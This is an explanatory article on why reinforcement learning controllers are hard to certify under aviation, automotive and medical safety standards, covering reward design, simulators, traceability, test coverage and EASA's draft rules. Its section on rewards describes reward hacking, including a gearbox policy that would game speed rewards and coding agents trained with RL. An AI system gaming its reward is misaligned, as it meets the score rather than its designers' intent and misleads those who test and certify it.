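# Certifying Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Use in Aircraft, Road Vehicles and Medicine

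## The basics of reinforcement learning and safety certification

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to score higher next time. Researchers have applied RL to driving, flight, air traffic control, energy systems and the choice of medical treatment. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety requirements. Most of the difficulty in certifying RL programs arises because RL ranks them by their average score over many attempts, whereas a certifier wants to know how, and how often, a program could hurt someone.

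### How reinforcement learning works

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes RL from supervised learning by what the program learns from. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "aircraft" or "bird", and training narrows the gap between the program's answers and the labels. In RL, the learning program, called an agent, learns without labels by practising in an environment and receiving rewards for the effects of its actions.

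Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the British air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter, has trained an agent of this kind to direct simulated air traffic over London. A case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes its parts, and they fit the general loop well:

1. The agent observes the state, a description of the situation at that moment. Here it is a list of numbers: the bearings, distances and height differences between aircraft, the time since the last instruction, and how far each aircraft has strayed from its route.
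2. The agent acts. Its policy, the trained rule that turns a state into an action, is a small neural network. The network gives each possible instruction (turn left or right, climb, descend) a probability, and the agent draws one.
3. The simulator moves the traffic on by one step and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward function combines three aims: keeping aircraft apart, keeping them on their routes, and not issuing excessive or oscillating instructions.
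4. The training algorithm updates the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Bluebird uses Proximal Policy Optimisation, which keeps each update small so that one bad step does not ruin the policy.

The loop then starts again, over many thousands of practice runs, or episodes.

The mathematical model behind the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it by sets of states, actions and rewards, together with a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters for the future. A flight controller whose state omits ice on the wings breaks this condition, because the same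 control movement in the same recorded state will have different results depending on the ice.

The agent's goal is to maximise reward over the long run rather than at the next step. Sutton and Barto write the discounted return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends, provided that the rewards are bounded. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the return to expect when starting there and following that policy:

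$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

Training looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return. This objective is not equivalent to a safety requirement, even when the reward function includes a large penalty for accidents, partly because of discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty one minute away counts for about a quarter of one per cent of its full value, so it barely affects what the policy learns to do now.

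The expectation matters more, because an agent that maximises expected reward will accept occasional failures if its other rewards outweigh them. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans, earning 1 point per can and losing 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose that a search brings in three cans on average, that a search begun on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and that a search begun on a low battery runs it flat one time in ten. If the robot always recharges when low, it earns an average of 2 points a step. If it never chooses to recharge, it earns 2.5 but runs flat about once every twelve steps. With $\gamma$ close to 1, training will therefore favour never choosing to recharge. A penalty above 9 would reverse the ranking, but the designer would have to know the probabilities in advance to choose it.

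A reward function can also reward the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, note more generally that standard RL does not account for the safety of individual decisions. One remedy is constrained RL, which measures harm separately from reward and maximises reward while keeping the average total harm below a limit, though a single run can still exceed that limit.

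### Simulators and frozen policies

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. It needs a very large number of trials, and a partly trained policy's errors could be dangerous in an aircraft, a car or a hospital. For both reasons, as Imrie and colleagues describe, developers of physical systems usually train the policy in a simulator and then move it to the real machine, sometimes training it further there.

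The simulator then replaces the data set used in supervised learning, and Imrie and colleagues apply the usual tests of data quality to it. It must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the conditions in which the system will operate (completeness), and give the policy the same sort of input that the real sensors will (relevance). Training must also bring the agent back to the situations it needs to practise (balance). Any remaining difference between behaviour in the simulator and in the world is the simulation gap. This gap remains a concern for the Bluebird simulator, even though it draws on records of more than 20 million flights. The agent trained on clean, complete inputs, but live radar and flight-plan data can arrive late, noisy or not at all, and the agent and the supervising controller might have no obvious sign that this had happened.

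Once training ends, the developer can freeze the policy, so that it no longer changes in service, or let it keep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a frozen model "locked" and defines it as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution can fail this definition even if its parameters are frozen, unless its developer makes it always take the most probable action. The FDA's example of RL in medicine is a program that keeps learning in service, adjusting its treatment recommendations for chronic illness according to how patients respond.

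Test results for a frozen policy apply to the same function that will later fly or drive, whereas a policy that learns in service may differ next month from the one that passed. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reports that the first efforts to certify machine learning in aviation concentrate on frozen models. Medical regulation has an intermediate option. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned modifications in advance, along with how it will validate them and an assessment of their effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each.

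A frozen policy can become less suited to its surroundings as traffic patterns, sensors and patient populations change.

### Who supplies the evidence and who judges it

In aviation, the manufacturer supplies the evidence and an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), judges it. According to the FAA's advisory circular *Means of Compliance Considerations*, an applicant must show that it complies with every applicable requirement, tell the agency how it has shown this, and certify that it has complied. If the FAA itself then finds that the design complies and has no unsafe features, the applicant is entitled to a type certificate, which covers the design rather than a single aircraft.

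The FAA sorts the ways of showing compliance into design review, analysis, testing and inspection, and it counts computer simulation as a form of analysis. It approves the data that an applicant submits, not the technique that produced them, and it keeps no list of approved computer codes. An applicant who uses a well-known training algorithm or a widely used simulator therefore still has to show that the results are valid for the product in question. The agency is also wary of evidence from earlier approvals, because service history has shown that old data may not fit an altered design. A retrained policy is an altered design, so by the same reasoning its maker would have to justify any reuse of its predecessor's test results.

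Four kinds of document come up throughout this field, and they differ in force:

- A law or regulation binds everyone it covers. For civil aviation in the European Union the main one is Regulation 2018/1139, with more detailed implementing rules beneath it.
- A standard is a method or set of practices that an industry or standards body publishes. DO-178, for example, is the core document on airborne software, from the American standards organisation RTCA. It has no legal force of its own.
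- A means of compliance is a way of meeting a requirement that the authority accepts. A standard can become one. Applicants can also propose their own, and in a circular on the airworthiness rules for smaller aeroplanes the FAA (2017) explains how to submit a proposal.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for one stated use. Its author is normally the developer or operator of that system.

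A developer can follow a standard fully and still fail to meet the legal requirements if the authority has not accepted that standard for the purpose. Authorities also expect more rigour when a failure could do more harm. Aviation does this with development assurance levels, which range from A for potentially catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety.

### Approval before use, type approval and self-certification

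Medical devices, like aircraft, usually need official authorization before they reach users. The FDA reviews AI-enabled devices through three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices. The agency looks for reasonable assurance that a device is both safe and effective, so a harmless but ineffective treatment policy would not pass. However, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank in Washington, notes that the FDA often does not expect a submission for software that supports general wellness or self-management, such as weight logs and medication reminders.

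In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal safety standards for cars but does not approve vehicles. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) describes a process in which the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets every applicable standard. The law requires the manufacturer to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA enforces the standards afterwards through a programme of compliance tests that it has run since 1968, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $27,168 each. Equipment that no standard covers does not need certification, but if NHTSA or the manufacturer finds a safety-related defect in it, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy.

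Europe uses type approval for cars. The maker submits a vehicle type to a national approval authority, which checks it against the common rules before sale. The approval then covers every vehicle that conforms to the type. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, which The Intercooler, a motoring magazine, likens to letting drivers judge for themselves whether they are sober enough to drive.

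That comparison is a little unfair, since a vehicle maker that certifies carelessly faces recalls and lawsuits as well as fines. The main difference is when the regulator sees the evidence. An aviation authority can refuse a learned controller before it enters service because the evidence is weak, while NHTSA will often see the maker's evidence only after something has gone wrong. For American road vehicles, more of the public evidence therefore comes from driving that has already taken place.

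### What regulators mean by trustworthiness

Regulators increasingly ask for "trustworthy" AI, which covers more than safety in the narrow sense of an acceptably low rate of harm. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides trustworthiness into four themes: assurance of the AI system, including management of its data; transparency and explainability; human oversight; and ethics and public acceptance. Cybersecurity recurs in the questions it suggests authorities ask applicants.

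Data quality covers how developers select, label, protect and check training data, and whether that data represents real operation. For RL, it must also cover the simulator and, arguably, the reward function, which influences the finished policy as much as any data set.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the explanation. In the Bluebird case study, which imagines a future supervised trial with live traffic, the controller on duty has seconds to decide whether a recommended turn makes sense. A developer wants to know which part of the reward function led the system to recommend such turns, and a regulator wants evidence tied to established competency standards. The Bluebird network's decisions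 are hard to explain even though it has only about 8,320 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Human oversight means giving a person a workable role, with the training, alerts and authority to override the system. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. One reason, according to the Bluebird case study, is that people who mostly watch a good automatic system lose track of the situation and are then badly placed to step in when it fails. Explaining the system's decisions might keep them engaged, but reading the explanations also takes attention away from the traffic.

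Security concerns deliberate interference, such as tampering with sensor inputs. Aviation rules required security assessments before machine learning arrived, and EASA keeps the principles of those assessments while adding guidance for AI.

It is still disputed whether good performance can make up for poor explanations. EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but its framework also provides for mitigating the risk that remains when a system's workings can't be fully explained. Its 2024 guidance left RL for a later edition. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft that adds RL to the framework.

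### The kinds of evidence

Developers and researchers offer several kinds of evidence for learned controllers. The question to ask of each is what claim it can carry:

- Mathematical proofs: does the proof cover the real system, or only a model of the policy and its surroundings?
- Training experiments, with adversarial disturbances or safety constraints: does a better result in the experiment support any claim about a different task or a stronger disturbance?
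- Runtime monitors and flight tests: can a separate safeguard make the system safe enough even if nobody trusts the policy, and under what conditions did anyone test it?
- Simulation and road data: how low a failure rate can this many hours or miles support, and for which roads and weather?
- Patient records and clinical trials: do the data show that the policy would help patients, or only that its advice resembled what doctors did when patients recovered?
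- Safety cases: does the argument connect the separate pieces of evidence to the claim that the system is safe for its stated use?

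## Why a learned policy does not fit existing safety standards

Four long-standing standards apply to most of the software in this field: DO-178C for airborne software, ARP4754B for the aircraft systems that contain it, ISO 26262 for electronic systems in road vehicles, and IEC 62304 for medical software. They were written for programs that engineers design by deciding what the program must do, writing code that does it, and checking the code against those requirements. A trained policy is instead produced by an algorithm that adjusts several thousand or several million numbers until the score is high enough, so nobody writes the rules inside it.

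The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, though there may be others. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level, including any that don't fit a learned policy.

### Failure rates and assurance levels

For large aeroplanes, the acceptable probability of a failure depends on its consequences. The table gives the limits in the FAA's 2024 advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* and the matching development assurance level (DAL).

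| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
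| Minor | Slightly reduced margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA's rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. By the same reasoning, a designer should put a safeguard between the policy and the aircraft so that one wrong command cannot destroy it.

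Engineers can estimate such rates for parts that wear out or break at random. Software faults are design errors, present from the first flight, and complex software has too many states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance for complex systems, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code, with the rigour set by the DAL. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Level A approval is evidence of how carefully people developed the software, but nobody has measured whether it fails less than once in a billion hours.

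A trained network fits neither scheme well. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, consider a network that must recognise an object with 98% probability. If it does exactly this, it meets its requirement and still fails 2% of the time, though no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Safety engineers could use the 2% in their calculations like a hardware failure rate, but the figure applies only to data like the test data. How to calculate reliability on other data is an open research question.

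Aviation already certifies some systems with probabilistic performance. Luettig and colleagues mention satellite navigation, which for some uses must be accurate to 0.124 nautical miles 95% of the time. The comparison with learned policies is limited because engineers know the main causes of navigation error, such as satellite geometry, and can model them.

Cars and medical devices have their own scales. ISO 26262 assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) according to how severe a hazard is, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well the driver could control it. IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by the injury it could contribute to. Both scales letter their levels in the opposite order from aviation's, so ASIL D and class C are the strictest.

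### Requirements before code

Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. ARP4754B applies the same top-down approach to the aircraft and its systems, and developers also show that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. Under ISO 26262, developers refine safety goals into software requirements. IEC 62304 also begins with software requirements, and for class C software it adds a detailed design of every unit.

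Requirements in the upper layers, such as "Recognise a runway sign from 75 metres", are no harder to write for a network than for any other system. Those in the lower layers are harder because nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels make a sign, which is usually why the developer chose machine learning. According to Luettig and colleagues, the data sets, performance metrics and training algorithm specify the behaviour indirectly. If the training images include no snow, the network in effect has no requirement about snow, even if the written document has one.

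Another difficulty with ISO 26262 is that it deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, and a network can misjudge an unusual scene without malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards of that kind.

### Traceability and the lack of explanations

Traceability means that an engineer can find the code that implements any requirement and the requirement that justifies any piece of code. This lets reviewers discover missing functions and functions that nobody asked for.

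In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined how the DO-178C objectives apply to a neural network and concluded that developers can't meet the traceability objectives for the trained model. Their reason was that the model's behaviour lies mainly in weights set by a learning algorithm, which people can't match to functions. An EASA report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

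When people complain that networks lack explainability, they mean in practice that an engineer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication by hand, and still not know why the output was "turn left". The weights produce the behaviour in combination, and no single weight stands for anything. Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, and others plot how the output changes as one input varies. These methods help developers find faults, but they summarise behaviour around the cases that somebody examined, so they can't replace a design that a reviewer can read from end to end.

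IEC 62304's traceability requirement is easier to satisfy because it links requirements, tests and risk controls, but not necessarily individual lines of code. A medical network can technically meet it, but this does not establish what else the network does.

### Test coverage

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 recommends the same three measures, and recommends MC/DC most strongly at ASIL D. IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer set its own acceptance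 criteria.

These measures reveal gaps in ordinary software. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes conventional level B code for a drone. Initial tests covered less of several files than the developers expected, and closing the gaps took repeated testing.

Measuring code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because the code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and every input runs through all of them. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage, so a developer could meet the coverage objective with a single test. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but according to Luettig and colleagues, studies found that this does not cover behaviour in the same way.

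### Predictable behaviour

A frozen policy that always takes its most probable action meets DO-178C's assumption that the same input always gives the same output, although *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neural networks break this assumption. Such a policy also meets the FDA's definition of a locked model. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also argues that a network's outputs are consistent with the data behind them and are not random.

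The harder problem is predicting how the policy will behave on inputs that were not tested. A colour image of only 128 by 128 pixels can take more than $10^{118{,}000}$ different values. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes the general point that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over such a space. Ordinary programs can also have enormous input spaces, but testers divide the inputs into groups that the code treats alike. If the code compares altitude with 1,000 feet, a few tests on each side of that figure can represent all the others. A neural network has no such readable comparison, so a correct output for one input is weaker evidence about similar inputs.

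### Controlled change

All four standards require version control and a record of every change, which suits networks quite well. Dmitriev and colleagues found that developers can meet the version management objectives at any assurance level, though the data sets may be unusually large.

The effect of a change is harder to work out for a learned policy than for conventional code. When someone modifies approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which identifies what changed, what the change affects and which checks to repeat. A small correction to conventional code often affects only a few functions. Retraining can alter every weight at once, so there is no clear way to tell which of the old behaviour remains valid. Frozen networks also need updating as their surroundings change, and Luettig and colleagues note that software updates trigger recertification, which is slow and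 expensive.

Aviation's standards bodies had listed most of these problems by 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) compared the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning, and set out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, AIR6988 concluded that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence on its own.

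### A case study at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless found a way to comply with DO-178C for level D functions, whose failure has only minor effects. In their workflow, developers train the network as part of system design and hand it to the software team as a finished set of low-level requirements. The two worst problems do not arise at level D, because DO-178C has no objectives there for checking low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage.

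*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* assigns design assurance levels to a hypothetical classifier that finds runway signs in camera images. Level D is enough if the classifier only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. The level rises to C if the classifier can brake the aircraft, and to B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot.

The team took 500 labelled images from a flight simulator, covering four airports, and kept 30% for testing. They added about 50 real images, mostly from videos filmed in cockpits. Colleagues reviewed the training images as part of the requirements, and the team sorted the test images into folders by the requirement each one tested. When the network fell short, they examined its mistakes, corrected or added images and trained it again. The network eventually exceeded 99% average precision on the real and synthetic test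 images combined, against a requirement of 95%.

The researchers concluded that a developer could meet all the level D objectives. They examined eleven in detail and left three of those, on software architecture and the target computer, to conventional methods. The study is good evidence that a developer can complete the paperwork, but weaker evidence about the classifier, because 50 real images are few and the team had used test failures to guide further training.

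Collins Aerospace has since built a product at the same level, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a slower algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed to a means of compliance for it. For level C, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022) and related work by the sign classifier's developers study combining dissimilar networks so that each could be held to level D. This approach relies on the networks failing independently, which Luettig and colleagues regard as unproven.

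The level D argument does not carry over to RL, because it is limited to supervised networks that stay fixed in service. A frozen RL policy stays fixed, but it is not trained by supervised learning. A reviewer can check whether a photograph labelled "runway sign" is labelled correctly, so it is reasonable to treat the images as requirements. RL has no labels to review. The policy's behaviour is determined by the reward function, the simulator and whatever the policy happened to do during training. There is also no correct answer to compare with each output, because whether a turn was right may depend on what happens a minute later. Many of the controllers that people want to train would also be well above level D.

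### The reward in place of a specification

In 2017, reinforcement learning looked like one of the easier kinds of machine learning to certify. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA report, described it as apparently the most transparent and best understood kind. Its example was an automatic gearbox that learns a table of values for shifting up, shifting down or staying in gear, with one row for each combination of road speed, engine speed and gear. With road speeds up to 30 metres per second in steps of 1, engine speeds in steps of 500 rpm and five gears, the table has about 1,700 rows. Once learning stops, an engineer can read every row and check that none for first gear leads to a downshift.

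Larger problems involve too many situations to list in a table. By 2024, the most promising applications used deep neural networks, which can handle far more situations, according to *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024). But without the list, the engineer loses the transparency that van Wesel and Goodloe had in mind.

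The gearbox also shows that a reward can omit a safety requirement, a problem that has nothing to do with networks. Its designer gives a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time taken, and smaller rewards along the way that depend on current speed. There are penalties for taking more than 40 seconds and for any action that would break the gearbox. The safety requirements, which are listed separately, include keeping the engine between 1,000 and 6,000 rpm (except that it may drop lower in first gear) and not shifting twice in immediate succession. No term in the reward covers shifting twice. Training could therefore work as designed and still produce a policy that earns the highest possible score while violating that requirement.

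The chess program that learns to capture pieces but loses the game is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The gearbox could do the same. Suppose the small rewards for speed are too generous and each practice run ends at 30 metres per second. The best-scoring policy might then pick a poor gear, cruise at 29 metres per second to collect rewards, and speed up just before the 40-second deadline. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research and write code, describes reward hacking as the common failure in training them with RL. Those systems don't steer vehicles, but the cause is the same, because optimisation favours whatever scores well, even if the designer did not intend it. Testing the policy with the same reward function will not reveal the problem, so a certifier needs measures of safety that were not used in training.

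Writing better requirements is difficult. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider the rule that a system should "not behave erratically", which is too vague to check. A more precise rule, such as a limit on how often the controller may shift, may allow other kinds of erratic behaviour that the original rule prohibited.

### A worked example: crossing a junction

As with the can-collecting robot, a reward function that penalises the right hazard still has a risk tolerance built into it. Suppose that a car at a junction can cross or wait, as a one-off choice. Crossing safely earns 10, waiting earns 0 and a collision costs $C$. If the probability of a collision is $p$, the expected reward for crossing is

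$$10(1-p) - Cp$$

This is greater than zero, and crossing is therefore the better choice, whenever

$$p < \frac{10}{C+10}$$

With $C = 990$, the best policy crosses whenever the risk of collision is below 1%. In bad enough traffic, this penalty permits nearly one collision in every hundred crossings, even though the designer may have considered it severe. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires a $C$ of about 10 million.

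A penalty that large creates a different problem. Suppose that the true risk is exactly one in a million and that the policy practises a million crossings. The probability that none of them ends in a collision is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

In 37% of training runs, the policy never encounters a collision, so each crossing appears to be worth 10 and the size of the penalty has no effect on what the policy learns. In another 37%, exactly one collision cancels the rewards from all the other crossings, leaving an average of zero. In the remaining 26%, there are two or more collisions and the average is negative. Training the same car at the same junction with the same reward function can therefore produce a policy that crosses readily or one that avoids crossing, depending on chance. At a risk of one in a billion, about 99.9% of such runs would contain no collisions.

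Developers can make dangerous events more frequent in the simulator so that the policy has enough examples to learn from. They then have to correct for the altered frequencies, or the policy will learn to act as if the real world were more dangerous than it is.

### Data and errors that depend on the policy

In supervised learning, the developer can finish the data set and have it reviewed before training starts. An RL policy produces its own data during training. If it learns early on to avoid high engine speeds, it will rarely visit them again, and its behaviour there will be based on a few early trials. To limit this, training algorithms make the policy explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse than the best one known. The gearbox does this by choosing an action at random with a small probability. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that exploration improves learning but conflicts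 with the requirement that a safety-critical system not behave erratically, so developers either confine exploration to the simulator or restrict it and risk a worse policy.

A policy's actions also affect the situations it faces next. The runway sign classifier handles each image separately, so one mistake does not cause another. But a controller that turns too far may put the aircraft in a situation that the controller seldom practised, where another mistake is more likely. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) separates methods that check one decision at a time from those that follow the policy and its surroundings over many steps. Methods of the second kind can capture such chains of events, but they need more computation and a model of how the surroundings respond. Without that model, as van Wesel and Goodloe explain, any action might lead to any state,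 so no sequence can be ruled out.

The number of decisions is itself a problem. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were catastrophic, staying within one failure per billion hours would require fewer than about three wrong decisions in 100 trillion. Most mistakes are recoverable, so the true requirement is looser, but nobody can work out how much looser from the accuracy of single decisions.

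A reviewer also cannot always recognise a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a policy may enter a temporarily bad state to reach a better one. An aircraft that turns towards other traffic might be starting an efficient route around it or heading for a collision, and the single command looks the same in both cases. For safety-critical uses, they would forbid states close to disaster, though this restricts exploration and may make the policy less efficient.

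### The simulator as evidence, and the effect of retraining

Engineers have long used simulators to test controllers designed by other means. In RL, the simulator also shapes the controller, so its faults matter more. If a simulator underestimates drag at one unusual angle, the fault will probably affect a few test results for a conventional autopilot. An RL policy, however, learns by trying many actions and keeping those that score well. If the fault raises the score for flying at that angle, training will steer the policy towards it, and the policy will appear to work in test flights in the same simulator.

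The applicant therefore has to defend the simulator as well as the policy. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for similar evidence about the simulated version of the machine that the policy controls. A policy trained on a simulated aircraft that always responds at the same speed learns that aircraft's limits, and may perform badly if a worn actuator or a slow data link adds a delay.

Aviation rules on tool qualification offer a partial precedent. Under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool whose output becomes part of the software unless they verify that output some other way. A training algorithm and its simulator together resemble a code generator, but nobody can check the resulting policy line by line. Luettig and colleagues add that machine learning involves many more tools than ordinary development, and that some, such as data management tools, don't fit the existing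 categories.

A developer who corrects the simulator or adjusts the reward function has to retrain the policy. The new policy will explore differently, collect different data and may end up behaving differently, including in situations unrelated to the change. Two training runs can produce different policies even if only the random numbers used in training differ. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat a retrained policy as a new model, which needs to be certified again for safety-critical use.

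## New rules for machine learning in aviation, road vehicles and medicine

Regulators in all three sectors have begun to write rules for machine learning. The new European aviation proposals cover model training in detail, but they are still drafts, and the ones closest to adoption leave out reinforcement learning (RL). Road vehicle regulators concentrate on how the finished product behaves. Medical regulators ask how the model in each device was trained and have no separate requirements for RL.

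### EASA's drafts for aviation

EASA has set out its expectations in concept papers. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive. They are not binding on their own, but EASA can refer to them in a certification review item, a document that settles how one project will handle an unusual issue. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

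In these early projects, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will not approve machine learning in components at assurance levels A or B, and it expects supervised training that ends before the system enters service. It also will not lower a learned component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. An RL flight controller whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore fall outside the policy because of both its level and its training method.

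The agency then published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is draft regulatory material for public comment. The work builds on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The proposal would turn that guidance into detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The agency intends to add RL later, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace.

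Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal was still to come. The second proposal matters because the first is generic, and EASA still has to connect its specifications to the separate rules for aircraft, air traffic equipment and other areas.

EASA first covers RL in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which works from facts and rules that people write down, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA says this is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap and that a consolidation phase will follow. RL is thus at the exploratory stage that supervised learning reached several years earlier. To give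 the new material legal force, EASA would have to finish the paper, propose specifications based on it, consult again and adopt them.

### AI levels

EASA sorts applications by what the human user does. In the version that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in 2026, there are four levels:

- At Level 0, the system gathers or analyses information without dealing directly with a user and without any link to a decision.
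- At Level 1, it helps a person to take in information or to decide. A network that recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot belongs here.
- At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it. The Bluebird air traffic agent would probably fall here if it issued instructions under a controller's supervision.
- At Level 3, it can carry out operations with limited human intervention in real time, or none.

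These levels are separate from development assurance levels, which depend on the consequences of failure. A camera system that only advises a pilot landing in fog would be Level 1, but bad advice could be catastrophic. A small drone that inspects a fenced-off site by itself could be Level 3 even if its failure would injure nobody. Issue 02 therefore includes a chapter on scaling its objectives to the risk.

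Many controllers that researchers train with RL act several times a second, so a person can watch the result but can't approve each action. Such a controller would be at Level 2 only if the overseer had enough time and information to take over. Otherwise it would be closer to Level 3, for which EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, who remains responsible for the system's decisions.

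### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's adaptation of development assurance to trained models. Developers must show, through planned work and with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, perform well on inputs that were not in its training data (generalisation), and be robust to noise and adverse conditions.

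Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design to code, then up the right side, testing each layer against the one opposite. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. The idea came out of a 2020 project by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based guidance for aircraft. For the runway sign classifier described earlier, the steps in Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) would work roughly as follows:

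1. Engineers write the requirements for the system and assign some of them to the learned component, such as the distance at which it must recognise a sign.
2. They collect, label and check the images, and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. They choose the type of network, the training algorithm and the measures of success.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify the result on images that played no part in training. This completes the first V.
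6. Programmers convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. Testers check that the converted model behaves like the trained one and works with the rest of the system.
8. Reviewers check the data and the learning process independently, and testers verify the component and then the whole system against the original requirements.

Converting the model in step 6 can change its behaviour, for example if programmers round its weights to fit it on a smaller computer. EASA expects the applicant to document every such change and show that it does no harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that changing the computer after approval triggers an impact analysis, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

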